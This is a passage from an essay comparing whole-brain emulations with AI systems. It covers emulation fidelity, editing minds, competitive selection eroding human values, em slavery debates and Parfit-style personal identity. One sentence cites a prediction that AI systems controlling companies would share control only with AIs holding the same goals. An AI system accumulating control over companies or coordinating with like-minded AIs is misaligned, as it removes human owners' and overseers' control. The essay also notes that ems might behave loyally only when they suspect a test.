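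The two lawyers would have more trouble. Unless someone could catch a cheat, their agreement on fees would last only if each cared about the other or about a shared aim. Such human attitudes would also matter if a clan wanted its members to support a John who could never repay it, or to keep helping one another after years apart. The twin experiments give some reason to expect extra cooperation of this kind among people, but they don't show that it would be strong enough to hold a clan together.

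Other human attitudes make unity harder. People fear death, get jealous and want a particular house or husband for themselves. An employer of ems has to find unusual people who don't mind ending after an hour. An AI system with no wish to continue wouldn't need a contract or devotion to its copies. Shared goals could still matter among AI systems, and Arbel (2026) expects those that control companies to share control only with others that have the same goals.

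## Would an imperfect or edited emulation still think like a human?

The comparison between humans and AI uses an emulation with exactly the psychology of the person scanned. Real builders might fail to achieve this, or might change the emulation on purpose. How much this matters depends on what changes. If a scanning error made a cautious lawyer a little bolder, she would no longer be quite the same person, but predictions about how people react to being copied would still apply to her, because plenty of human lawyers are bold. Those predictions would no longer apply if the error left her unable to want anything.

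### Five emulations, from most to least human

The table ranks five cases by how much human psychology each would probably keep. An edited emulation is listed last because it could fall almost anywhere in the ranking.

| Emulation | Over a minute | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Human | Human |
| Composite of many brains | Human, but nobody in particular | Could grow into somebody |
| Unable to form lasting memories | Human | Like a person with severe amnesia |
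| Neural network trained to imitate an emulation | Like a human in familiar situations | Unknown |
| Deliberately edited | Depends on the edit | Depends on the edit and its side effects |

Early emulations would probably all be composites to some degree. Zanichelli and colleagues note that data on wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare, so builders might have to combine one person's wiring with measurements of other people's neurons. Averaging the wiring of many people would be much riskier. If a lawyer's memory of her first trial depends on a particular pattern of connections, the average of a thousand lawyers' brains won't contain a memory of that trial or any other. An emulation with averaged wiring might need something like a childhood before it could do any work.

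An emulation whose synapses never changed could think but not learn. The closest human case is Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He could hold a conversation and remembered his childhood, but he forgot people he had just met. He could still learn physical skills with practice, which the emulation could not. An emulated lawyer with fixed synapses would reach page five of a contract with no memory of page one, so even a copy that runs for an hour needs synapses that change as it learns.

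Engineers might also train a cheaper neural network to imitate an emulation. They would have much more training data than a diary provides, because they could question the emulation for as long as they liked and record her internal activity. But they would find it easier to imitate her next few seconds than the way she changes over a decade. Recording even one example of that change would mean running her for ten subjective years, which would cost about $700 million at five times human speed and the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour. The network might match her answers on every contract and still react quite differently from how she would to meeting a copy of herself, if no training example covered that.

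### Why small errors in learning could grow

A small error in the rules for learning may do more harm than one in the rules for signalling, which determine how a neuron responds to its inputs from one millisecond to the next. Learning keeps changing synapses for years, and each change builds on the last. Suppose a faulty rule strengthens some synapses by 0.1% a day more than the brain would have. Those synapses would be 3% too strong after a month, 44% too strong after a year, and 38 times as strong as they should be after ten years. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would reach the 44% error in under nine hours. Real brains have ways of restraining runaway synapses, but the builders would have to get those right too.

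Signalling errors can also be serious. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that if a program advances the model in time steps that are too long, neurons may fire in unison when they shouldn't. But builders would probably notice this soon after switching the model on. Brains also tolerate a lot of damage. Some people can think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue, and they often recover further over the following months because their remaining neurons adapt. An emulation with faulty learning rules would find it harder to compensate for its other faults in this way.

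Evidence that small changes in brain chemistry can alter a mind usually comes from drugs, lost sleep and gene variants. The evidence from drugs is good. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can stop people forming new memories while leaving old ones intact. In 2004 Catherine Harmer and colleagues gave healthy volunteers one of two antidepressants or a placebo for a week. The volunteers on antidepressants recognised fewer angry and fearful faces and remembered relatively more positive material, although their mood had not changed.

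Lost sleep can impair people without their noticing. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited some volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, they did as badly on tests as people who had gone up to two nights without any sleep, but were largely unaware of how much they had declined. An emulation with a similar fault might honestly report that she felt fine.

The evidence from genes is much weaker. Linssen and Koene mention that researchers have associated better working memory with a variant of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. But when Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò pooled the published studies in 2008, they found little if any association between this variant and cognitive performance. Linssen and Koene also report that hundreds of places in the genome are associated with intelligence scores, each accounting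 for a tiny part of the differences between people.

These findings don't show that minds are more sensitive to errors in learning than to errors in signalling. Benzodiazepines cause memory loss by acting on signalling, and lack of sleep impairs attention as well as memory. The way errors accumulate is a better reason to worry about the learning rules. The findings are reassuring in one respect, because a lawyer who takes antidepressants or sleeps badly still has a human psychology. An emulation of her with errors of that size would still be human, either as a different person or as the same person functioning less well. Larger errors could take her outside the human range. Linssen and Koene think that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might suffer from mental disorders that do not occur in nature.

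### Could an emulation lack desires?

A brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, might leave out wanting and feeling. In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum points out that serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons behave but don't appear in a connectome. In the worm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and synapse. He thinks this leaves two options. The functions that make up a mind may operate at a finer level than the neuron, in which case copying a mind requires far more data. Or the biological theory of consciousness may be true, and only the right living tissue can have experiences.

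Supporters of the biological theory, such as the philosopher Ned Block, appeal to an experiment in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. People can report only three or four of the twelve letters, but if the experimenter then picks out a row, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters but can use only a few, so being conscious of a letter can't simply mean having it available to report. Even if he is right, the experiment doesn't show that consciousness needs living tissue, because a program could also hold twelve letters briefly and pass on only four.

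Mandelbaum also argues that desire may require feeling. An emulation that felt nothing might therefore want nothing, and on many theories a mind without desires can't have beliefs either. Emulations would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

His point about chemistry is a good objection to copying only the wiring. But according to Linssen and Koene, the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom already considered eleven levels of detail, the finest of which included individual molecules. The argument about desire is hard to apply to a model with enough detail. A lawyer's hand moves because neurons send it a command, and those neurons fire because of signals from other neurons. A program that reproduced all these steps would send the command too. The emulated lawyer would therefore go on applying for jobs and complaining about the pay whether or not she felt anything,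 and predictions about wages and trust depend only on such behaviour. If she did nothing, the program would have failed to reproduce the brain's activity, and its builders could see that without a theory of consciousness.

### Testing the copy against the original

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match the original person's, and they propose many tests to measure it. Some compare brain activity, such as how often neurons fire and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. Others are ordinary psychological tests, such as the N-back test, in which someone watches a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. The emulation would also answer questions about private memories and take tests in the person's own profession. Testers would look for a match rather than a high score, so a dyslexic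 person's emulation should be dyslexic too.

Proofreading of a map of the fruit fly larva's brain suggests that the software that traces neurons can miss synapses. Linssen and Koene think missing synapses could erase or distort a person's memories, which is why the private memories matter.

They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also suggest testing an emulation straight after the upload, before she has reacted to her new life, which would help to separate faults in the program from changes in her outlook. But this is the worst time to look for errors in the learning rules, which might take months to have a visible effect. To look for those, the builders could run one copy for a subjective year in familiar surroundings and then test her again. Since scanning destroys the brain, they couldn't find out how the original would have changed in that year,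 and would have to compare the copy's changes with those usual in people like her. They also couldn't tell from her score on the N-back, a test of working memory, whether she would cheat a copy of herself.

### Can anyone edit a mind they don't understand?

Deliberate changes raise a different problem, because engineers may not know what to change. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an email exchange, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to old financial software with tangled logic. He says that even someone who had dozens of these programs, but only in the form that machines run and without the source code, would find it very hard to learn from them how to write a clean, general financial program.

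Rafal Smigrodzki, on the other side of the exchange, thought brains were much easier to take apart. He argued that they are modular and organise themselves by a few principles that engineers could learn. His evidence was that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. He expected that an em could keep her important memories and attitudes and delete the rest. Hanson replied that the electrode example alone doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software, and that nobody knows whether the principles are few. Hanson seems right about the example, because finding the signals for moving an arm is probably much easier than finding what makes a lawyer patient.

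Shulman describes a way to edit ems without understanding them. Operators could alter many copies to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes, and observe the results. He expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill. The operators would delete those and keep the few that had improved.

The cost of this search depends on the cost of running ems. Suppose, with invented odds, that one change in 10,000 makes a worker much better, and that each change takes a subjective week to test. Testing a million changes would find about 100 improvements. If an em costs $20 an hour, the search costs $3.4 billion, which a large company could afford. At $40,000 an hour, it costs $6.7 trillion. Small improvements would be more expensive to find because each test would need many copies. If a worker's output typically varies by 10% from week to week, an experimenter would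 need about 900 copies to be confident that a change had raised it by 1%. None of these week-long tests would detect slow harms, such as a change that drove people insane after ten years.

Hanson assumes that technicians will eventually have 1,000 useful tweaks. According to Peter McCluskey's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson allows for tweaks to double IQ at most before further ones achieve little. Small tweaks could still add up to a large change. If each of the 1,000 raised output by 0.1% and the gains multiplied, output would rise 2.7-fold. So Hanson and Shulman agree that useful changes exist, and disagree mainly about how much they could achieve.

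Hanson may also rely too much on the fact that brains are hard to understand. Nobody understands a large neural network in detail either, yet developers change its behaviour through further training, which automatically adjusts its connections to improve a score. Zanichelli and colleagues report that new software for simulating nervous systems can calculate similar adjustments, which researchers use to fit their models to data. An employer might one day use the same method to fit an em to a job, although the training could damage other parts of her mind.

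### Uploaded bonobos

McCluskey also describes a case where small changes have large effects. Brad Templeton argued in Boing Boing's *Brad Templeton speculates on post-human* (2002) that the first powerful uploaded minds might come from apes, because scientists usually experiment on animals first. In Bayesian Investor's *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), McCluskey supposes that an uploaded bonobo reaches human-level ability in one to ten years. Its owners use faster hardware, social pressure to learn, and repeated copying of the smartest bonobos, with small changes to some copies. He sees a 20% or greater chance that such a bonobo would then improve at least as quickly as a human uploaded later.

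He says he chose this scenario more to illustrate a risk than because he had strong arguments that it was likely. In its favour, he thinks bonobo minds are about as general-purpose as ours and credits them with "near-human language ability", which overstates their ability. Against it, he notes that IQ correlates modestly with brain size (a human brain is about three times the size of a bonobo's), and that adding many neurons to an existing mind may be difficult.

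McCluskey's story assumes that a few years of small changes could turn a bonobo into the equal of a human lawyer. If so, they could presumably also turn a human lawyer into something very unlike us. Hanson doubts that small changes can do this much, and the story is not evidence that they can. But it is a reason to specify how much editing a prediction about ems allows.

### The editing dilemma

Comparing ems with AI is a problem whether ems are hard or easy to edit. If editing is hard, ems stay human, but they differ from AI systems in another way, because developers retrain AI systems all the time. When an em demands a holiday and an AI system doesn't, the AI might have an alien mind, or somebody might just have been able to train it to suit its owner. If editing is easy, ems are more like AI systems in this respect, but we can't learn how people would behave by imagining an em whose owner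 has rewritten her.

The power to edit could lower an emulation's pay even if an employer never uses it. Imagine three versions of an emulated bookkeeper. Nobody can edit the first. An employer could edit the second but hasn't, and he has edited the third to enjoy working late. The first two have the same psychology, but the second might accept lower pay because she knows the employer could replace her with the third. Suppose they charge $6, $5 and $4 an hour. Of the $2 an hour the employer saves by hiring the third instead of the first, $1 comes from the threat of editing and $1 from the edit itself.

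The second case may not last long if competition pushes employers to use their power, but it is enough for a comparison at one firm. Some edits also matter much less than others. Making the bookkeeper 10% faster at arithmetic would hardly affect whether she trusts her copies, while removing her fear of deletion would affect almost every prediction about copies who last an hour.

The same distinction applies to the docile, hard-working ems that Caplan expects. If employers get them by choosing unusual people to emulate, the ems will still have a human psychology, though a rare one. Editing ems to make them docile and hard-working could produce a psychology that no human has, and the employer might not know when that had happened.

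### Changing a person without editing her

Even a perfect, unedited emulation might soon behave differently from the original. Linssen and Koene expect a person's personality, needs, desires and goals to change once she has left her biological body.

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the brain receives hormones and other chemical signals from the body. Without them, an emulated lawyer might never again feel nervous before a hearing in the way she used to. Mandelbaum considers the lack of a body a small obstacle, since anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely give it things to see and limbs to move, but these may not make up for the missing chemical signals. An emulation would also keep some needs that no longer served their original purpose. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that an emulation would never need food but would probably still need sleep, because the need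 for sleep is built into the brain.

Isolation would affect an em for the same reasons it affects a human. After a subjective year alone in a virtual office, the lawyer might well be depressed, as a prisoner in solitary confinement might be. Her depression would be a normal response to terrible conditions rather than a result of copying, and she would need company more than better software. A fair comparison between an em and a biological human would give both the same amount of company.

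Experimenters could test more directly how knowing that one is a copy affects an emulation. They could start two groups of copies from the same saved state, tell one group that they are copies, and let the other believe, in a convincing virtual world, that they are still the original human. Any consistent difference between the groups would come from that knowledge. The experiment would seriously deceive the second group, though the original human might have agreed to it before the scan.

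Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave especially loyally. Her loyalty would come from that suspicion, not from an edit to her mind, so she might stop behaving loyally if she could reliably recognise a test.

It would be harder to explain why working ems were calm about deletion. Life as an em might have changed their attitude, or, as Slate Star Codex suggests, only people who were already calm about it might have volunteered. Asking people for their views on deletion before the scan would help separate these explanations.

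An em could also seem like a different person if she were copied only when she was most alert, even though no one had altered her brain. If all of a surgeon's copies started work after the same good night's sleep, her colleagues would never see her after a bad night, and they might think she was more patient than the woman who was scanned.

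## Would human values survive competition among copies?

An employer who copies an emulated surgeon only after a good night's sleep changes what the surgeons at his hospital are like without altering her brain. Over many rounds of copying, choices like his could change what ems in general are like. That is a problem for the hopeful argument that a world run by ems should keep human values, which nobody can promise of a world run by designed AI systems. The argument is that ems would begin as people who love their children, enjoy music and disapprove of cruelty, and that few of them would want anyone to alter that.

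The argument is right about the values ems would start with, and it may be right about each em's values for as long as she runs. But if music lovers make fewer copies of themselves than other people do, a population can lose its love of music even if no individual stops loving it.

### From 1% to half in 95 rounds

Suppose 99% of emulated contract lawyers play the violin for half an hour of every ten-hour working day, and the other 1% have never wanted to play anything. The two types are equally good at law, so the non-players get through about 5% more contracts. If clients and lenders pay for new copies in proportion to the work each type does, the ratio of non-players to players grows by a factor of 1.05 in every round of copying. It starts at 1 to 99, so after n rounds it is

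1.05^n / 99.

The two types are equally common when 1.05^n = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94.

| Rounds of copying | Share of lawyers who don't play |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 95 | 51% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 190 | 99% |

How quickly a type spreads depends more on the size of its advantage than on how rare it is at the start. If only one lawyer in a million were a non-player, the type would need about 283 rounds to reach half, three times as many as before. Going from 1% to half takes 462 rounds with an advantage of 1%, and about 25 with an advantage of 20%.

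Ninety-five rounds would take nearly 2,400 years if each round were a human generation of 25 years, under eight years if each were a month, and just over three months if operators decided every morning which saved lawyers to run that day. Copying is also much more exact than having children. A violinist's daughter may be tone-deaf and doesn't inherit what her mother learned in lessons, but a copy of the violinist has both her musical ear and what she learned. Selection among copies can therefore act on habits and opinions as well as temperament.

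The 5% is the doubtful part of the model, because the lawyer may lose no work if half an hour of music leaves her fresher for the afternoon. Scarcity might also let the last violinists earn enough from concerts to stop their numbers from falling. And a lawyer with savings could pay for copies of herself because she wanted them, regardless of how many contracts they checked.

### Choosing a person, then changing her

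Selection would begin with the scan. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson expects that the first scans will destroy the brain, and that the first people scanned will be volunteers with high incomes at the peak of their careers, followed soon afterwards by the most promising young children. A lawyer who has a family and plays in a string quartet has more to lose by volunteering than one who does neither. If non-players were 1% of all lawyers but 10% of the volunteers, they would reach half the population after about 45 rounds instead of 94.

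Once copies of the best person scanned for a job fill every position, employers can't get better workers by copying alone. Suppose ability at the job follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores. The best of 1,000 people would score about 149, the best of a million about 173, and the best of everyone alive a little under 200. Each copy would also keep the original person's tastes and memories of childhood and friends, which an employer may have no use for but can't leave out.

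This limit is only partly reassuring, because the human range already includes people who have no friends and people who feel no guilt. If the best lawyer on Earth is one of them, copying alone could fill the legal profession with people like her.

Editing removes the limit, or at least moves it. An employer no longer has to find a brilliant lawyer who was born indifferent to music, because he can take the best lawyer and try to remove the interest in music. Each round of edits starts from the winner of the last one, so after enough rounds the winners could lie well outside the human range. Hanson expects useful edits to run out fairly soon, in which case the limit would move outwards and then hold. If he is wrong, selection could continue until it met limits unrelated to human nature.

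### Sleep, music and a conscience

What competition does to a human trait depends mainly on what the trait costs an employer.

| Trait | Possible examples | What competition does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Raises output | Concentration, pride in good work | Spreads it |
| Can't be removed without damage | Sleep, perhaps self-awareness | Leaves it until someone finds a safe way to remove it |
| Costs nothing | A favourite colour, a regional accent | Leaves it to luck |
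| Costs output | Long holidays, violin practice | Makes it rarer |

A trait can disappear by chance even if it doesn't reduce anyone's earnings. If one person in ten has a certain accent and a thousand clans end up with most of the work, about a hundred of those clans will have the accent. If a single clan takes all the work, there is a 90% chance that the accent disappears.

A trait that nobody can remove safely is protected only until someone learns how, after which it may become an avoidable burden. In a comment on Econlib, a reader suggested that engineers would keep an em's intellect and remove her self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be removed while leaving the rest working. That is a good answer for now, but Hanson himself thinks ems might accept changes with effects like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes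 time and attention and ems don't need it to reproduce. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who quotes this passage in his Slate Star Codex review, remarks that he could already do much the same with enough of the antidepressant Paxil.

The same trait can also help in one job and cost money in another. A lawyer's conscience is valuable to a client who leaves her in charge of his savings and can't check on her, but it is a drawback to a client who wants her to hide his savings from his wife.

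### Work without play

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways in which competition among uploads could destroy most of what people value while the economy kept growing. In the first, uploads who care only for work displace those who spend time on humour, games, dancing and friendship. These activities may have helped our ancestors to survive and have children, but they might not make an upload more productive. In the second, uploads outsource their thinking. An upload who can rent a better module for arithmetic has no need to do sums, and the same may be true of finding the right words and eventually of deciding what to do. Uploads who insisted on doing everything themselves would be at a disadvantage. Bostrom feared that an economy made up of such modules might contain nobody who was conscious.

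People also dance and tell jokes to show their quality, and Bostrom considered whether this might help some of these activities survive competition. He was doubtful, since there could be duller ways to do that. Ems would have an excellent one, because a clan could show a bank how 500 earlier copies had performed and would have little need to charm it.

His first scenario is the violin model with bigger stakes, and it is persuasive to the extent that play reduces output. The second could happen even if engineers can't take a mind apart, as Hanson maintains. The lawyer could use outside software for one task after another, as people do with calculators, until the software did the whole job and her employer stopped paying for the hardware that ran her still-intact brain.

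### Would the workers at least be happy?

Hanson thinks the lives of ems would be worth living. In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes, he says poor ems would work most of the time but need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or hard labour, and could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. Since nearly everyone would be poor, poverty would carry little shame. He advises people who dislike this future to study it closely before rejecting it, as parents should do with a child they are thinking of disowning. "See what they enjoy and what fills them with pride", he writes in a passage that appears in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book on AI.

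Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds when employers select people who are happy working eighteen hours a day, but he objects anyway. *Brave New World* also had full employment and plenty of food, and the point of such novels is that people want more. He admits that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but he would still fight for them because they are his.

Hanson and Alexander are partly answering different questions. Hanson asks whether an em's life would be good by the em's own standards, and Alexander asks whether the things he cares about would still exist. A world of contented lawyers who had never wanted to hear a violin could satisfy Hanson, but it would not support the claim that ems keep human values.

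Competition doesn't guarantee contentment either. *Superintelligence 18* lists some of the things contentment would depend on, including whether happiness helps people work hard and whether employers would pick people who enjoy their jobs. An anxious lawyer who reads every clause twice might make fewer mistakes than a cheerful one, and clients would then pay for copies of the anxious one. Requiring an em's consent before copying her would prevent some of the worst lives, but it wouldn't prevent this one, because anxious people often take on more work than is good for them.

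### Caplan's docile slaves

Caplan (2016) thinks the search for good workers would end with people who have hardly any personality. He argues that humans will control the first emulated minds and choose whom to copy, and that without moral or legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is not knowing how much she can do. An owner could learn this by testing her copies, and would then know how much he could demand under threat of pain. But Caplan points out that docile slaves are more profitable, because nobody has to spend money on threatening them. American slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason, though choosing a docile person to scan would be quicker.

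Caplan thinks that sympathy, including sympathy for strangers, is most of what protects workers today. He says that Americans wouldn't enslave Canada even if it were profitable. But he expects people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in video games. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which everybody's attitude changes at once when someone turns out to be a machine. A reader replied with a short story about a household robot that shrieks when hit and whose owner feels dreadful about it, but neither the episodes nor the story is much use as evidence.

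Hanson answered by studying the economics of slavery. He distinguishes several ways to control a worker. At one extreme, the owner dictates every action and enforces it with pain, which suited rowing a galley or picking cotton. For work that needed judgement or goodwill, owners usually gave slaves some discretion and let them keep some of what they earned, an arrangement close to a debt or an ordinary job. Hanson thinks most em jobs would be complex, so owning an em would have little advantage over employing one. He also found no sign that people have valued docility much. In personality research, docility is mostly associated with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, and he found no data on what slave buyers paid for it.

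Hanson's own summary of slave prices suggests otherwise. Buyers in the American South paid more for a slave who came with a guarantee against running away, and less for one whose owner had chosen to sell rather than been forced to. They presumably suspected that owners chose to sell slaves who caused trouble. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought the whole review was too quick and wrong in places. For instance, Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the South's population, but the 1860 census found that they were roughly a third of the people in the slave states.

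How common slavery was in the past matters less for ems than it seems, because historical owners had to capture their slaves or raise them from birth. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, an owner with a single productive em could make enough copies to fill every job where slavery was profitable.

Caplan and Hanson also disagree about whether fear can produce good work at a difficult job. Hanson says that the few hundred most productive people alive are the best guide to ems, and that threats of pain do not motivate them at all. Caplan (2016) replies that those people are free to quit, as are nearly all the workers in the studies Hanson relies on. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists as a counterexample, since they worked in fear of execution and soon built a bomb. They are a poor example because they needed four years, even with a design that spies had brought from America, and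 Stalin rewarded the successful ones generously. The Americans had taken about three years without an existing design, and their scientists could resign, as Joseph Rotblat did.

Caplan's point about information is better. An owner who executes every slave below the 90th percentile kills nine in ten, which is a waste if he can't tell who could have done more. With copies he can tell, provided the work hardly varies. But Peter McCluskey, commenting on Econlib, noted that a human owner who checked on fast ems once a day would leave them unsupervised for three or four subjective years at a time, like the captain of a ship on a very long voyage. The supervisors would therefore have to be ems too, and McCluskey expects them to feel for their staff as human managers do. Caplan might answer that plantations chose overseers who lacked sympathy, and that an em economy could do the same.

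A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery* pointed out that if an em earns only 0.1% more than it costs to run her, a guard who costs 0.1% of her wage uses up the owner's entire profit. The same reader added that an owner could avoid this cost by terrorising one em while training her and then copying her. Every copy would already be afraid, even though the owner had never punished any of them.

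### What the first volunteers could demand

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argues that because the first scans destroy the brain, either the people scanned believe that ems are human and expect decent treatment, or someone is killing them against their will. This gives the first volunteers something to bargain with, but it protects everyone else only weakly, because one careless volunteer is enough to undermine it. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion thought it would be easy to find egoists who don't regard a copy as themselves and don't care what happens to it. Such a person wouldn't give up her life for a scan, but she might sell one on her deathbed to leave money to her children.

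Caplan also checked five pages of Hanson's book and judged 80% of the claims wrong. Hanson counted again in Overcoming Bias and found that Caplan had disputed 12 of 19 claims, or 63%. Half of those 12 objections came from Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like, never upset by events in their lives and never in disagreement with each other. Hanson asked Caplan to name any productive worker who fits that description.

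That is hard to do for research or management but easier for data entry, and Caplan and Hanson may have different jobs in mind. If docility saves 5% on supervising bookkeepers but reduces a laboratory's discoveries by 5%, copying will produce docile bookkeepers and argumentative scientists. A reader of Hanson's blog took the objection to Caplan further, observing that machines can already do the docile, service part of many jobs without any human character, and that people specialise in the rest. On that view, an employer who wants total obedience should buy software, leaving ems the work that needs somebody less obedient. Another reader thought docility gave no advantage on pay, since every em has to accept the market wage or not exist. The first reader's argument is more convincing now that AI systems do so much routine office work.

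### The boss's hand on the switch

Alexander worries less about which people employers choose than about what employers would do to them afterwards. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate, and an em has no heart or liver for them to harm. An employer could apply the effect to one part of an em's brain and leave it on all day. If an em lawyer began to wonder about philosophy while working on a contract, her employer would raise the dose. He could also control the parts of her brain that produce pleasure. Alexander considers this more abject than slavery, because the lawyer would never want to do or think about anything except her task.

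Alexander places this on a scale that ends in what he calls the Ascended Economy. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks whose only goal is growth then replace the shareholders, who wanted money for yachts, and the batteries go into trucks that carry ore to similar companies. Every change raises profits, but by the end nobody wants the batteries for anything. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between this and a world of heavily edited ems.

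Pleasure has the same drawback as pain for an employer, who has to know when to give it. A lawyer who feels blissful whatever she does has no reason to read the contract, so the employer must reward good work specifically. If he could recognise good legal work unaided, he would have less need of a lawyer. Controlling her pleasure might work horribly well where results are easy to measure, but elsewhere he would still depend on her caring about the client.

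Hanson complains that Caplan and Alexander both imagine that competition leads towards hell unless luck or strong moral feelings hold it back. The violin model doesn't assume this. The same 5% advantage would spread kindness if kind lawyers kept their clients longer. But kindness has no advantage in the model merely for being good, and Alexander's argument requires only that a few valuable things make copies slightly less competitive.

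### Taxes, quotas and private incomes

Bostrom's remedy in 2004 was to change which activities are rewarded. Suppose players and non-players are equally common, and a non-player produces 105 for every 100 that a player does. If a government takes 2.5 from each non-player and gives it to a player, both end up with 102.5, and their shares stop changing. The government would have to distinguish real music from people just sawing at a violin, but competition from other countries is a larger problem. A country of untaxed non-players would grow about 2.4% faster per round. If it began with 1% of world output, it would have half after about 191 rounds. Bostrom concluded that under such conditions only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could control the process.

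Limits on copying face the same difficulty abroad, and their effect at home depends largely on their design. A cap on the total number of ems would raise wages, but if the government sold the permits, non-players could outbid others and would spread as before. Selection between clans stops only if each clan has a fixed quota that it can't sell. Participants in *Superintelligence 18* discussed a softer version, in which each family of copies has to support its members from its own resources. One replied that an ordinary market already does this. Another pointed out that most people would still live in the most crowded families. If 100 families had equal incomes, and 99 of them kept ten members each while one kept 10,000, about 91% of all ems would belong to the large family and share 1% of the total income.

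People with wealth outside the labour market can go on doing things that don't pay. A lawyer who lives on her investments can play the violin all day. Suppose she and a rival start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and he reinvests all of his return while she spends a tenth of hers on music. After a century, her share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to 29%, but she is about 5,500 times richer than when she started. Falling behind him need not trouble her, as long as he can't use his larger share to take hers.

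Human values might survive among owners even if they vanished among workers. Alexander thinks ordinary humans could live for a while in enclaves beside the Ascended Economy, and Caplan expects humans to be rich and in charge as long as the workers are robot-like. Caplan's estimate of the risk that ems would seize humanity's property applies only to ems with a human psychology. For him, the main danger is therefore that ems would think like people, which is the premise of the hopeful argument.

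A quota on copies would work equally well on AI systems, since an inspector only has to count them. A tax needs somebody to tell favoured types from others, whether the workers are ems or AI systems, and private wealth protects play if the owners like playing. These protections don't require human workers, but resistance by the workers themselves does. An em could refuse an edit, insist on terms before a scan, or tell her manager that she is going to her daughter's wedding whatever the client says, and the manager might be human enough to let her. But competition would select against stubbornness as it does against music. If refusing edits reduces output by 5%, refusers fall from 99% of the workforce to half in the same 95 rounds.

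## Who owns, owes and survives when a person is copied?

A lawyer who insists on terms before her scan is bargaining for future people who will each remember being her. Whether she is also bargaining for herself depends on the answer to a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. In the thought experiment, surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, and both have his character and seem to remember his life.

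If a man is copied, the two resulting people can't both be him. If they were, they would also be the same person as each other, yet one could die while the other lived on. Something similar happens naturally when early embryos split into identical twins, as about 1 in 200 do. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog explains that neither twin is the same individual as the other, or as the embryo that split.

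It would be arbitrary to say that the man is only one of the two, since they have equally good claims. It would also be strange to say that he has died. If the surgeons had saved only the left half, most people would say he had survived, and it is hard to see how saving the right half as well could kill him. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. The man is connected to both people by what Parfit called relation R, which is mainly continuity of memory, character and intentions. R gives him what people want from ordinary survival, even though he is identical to neither person.

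### BioDave and DigiDave

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a scan that leaves a man called Dave unharmed and also produces an emulation of him. He calls the man BioDave and the emulation DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave, and most people would let him keep Dave's possessions and friends. But if Dave doesn't survive as DigiDave when his body lives, it is hard to see why he would survive as DigiDave when the scan destroys his body.

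One answer is that a person survives as whoever is most closely related to him, so Dave survives as BioDave if BioDave still exists and as DigiDave if BioDave is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to somebody else, and there is no clear answer when four exact copies start at once. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the scan as a division like Parfit's, in which Dave survives as both. He admits that this raises the uncomfortable question of whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave.

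In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker distinguishes types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Walker argues that uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that someone could have good reason to accept that loss. People who think a person survives only if her brain or body does would say that no emulation is the person scanned.

Chalmers also gives an argument for optimism. Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work exactly the same way. After 100 months he is entirely artificial, but it is hard to name the month in which he died. If he can survive replacement over 100 months, he should survive it over an hour or a few seconds, and replacing the whole brain at once is only slightly faster. A pessimist can reply that the stages in between are essential. A ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces the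 planks one at a time, but a replica built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers is inclined to think he would survive a destructive scan but would hesitate to have one, whereas he would happily accept gradual replacement. Gradual replacement would only postpone Parfit's problem, though, because once Dave was artificial, an operator could make three copies of him overnight.

Chalmers uses the same slow replacement to argue that an emulation would be conscious. Dave behaves as he always has and says he feels fine. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would have made the difference, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, he might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. That would be a far stranger mistake about his own mind than failing to notice how badly he was doing when short of sleep. Chalmers finds it more plausible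 that Dave would stay fully conscious.

### What philosophers and brain preservers think

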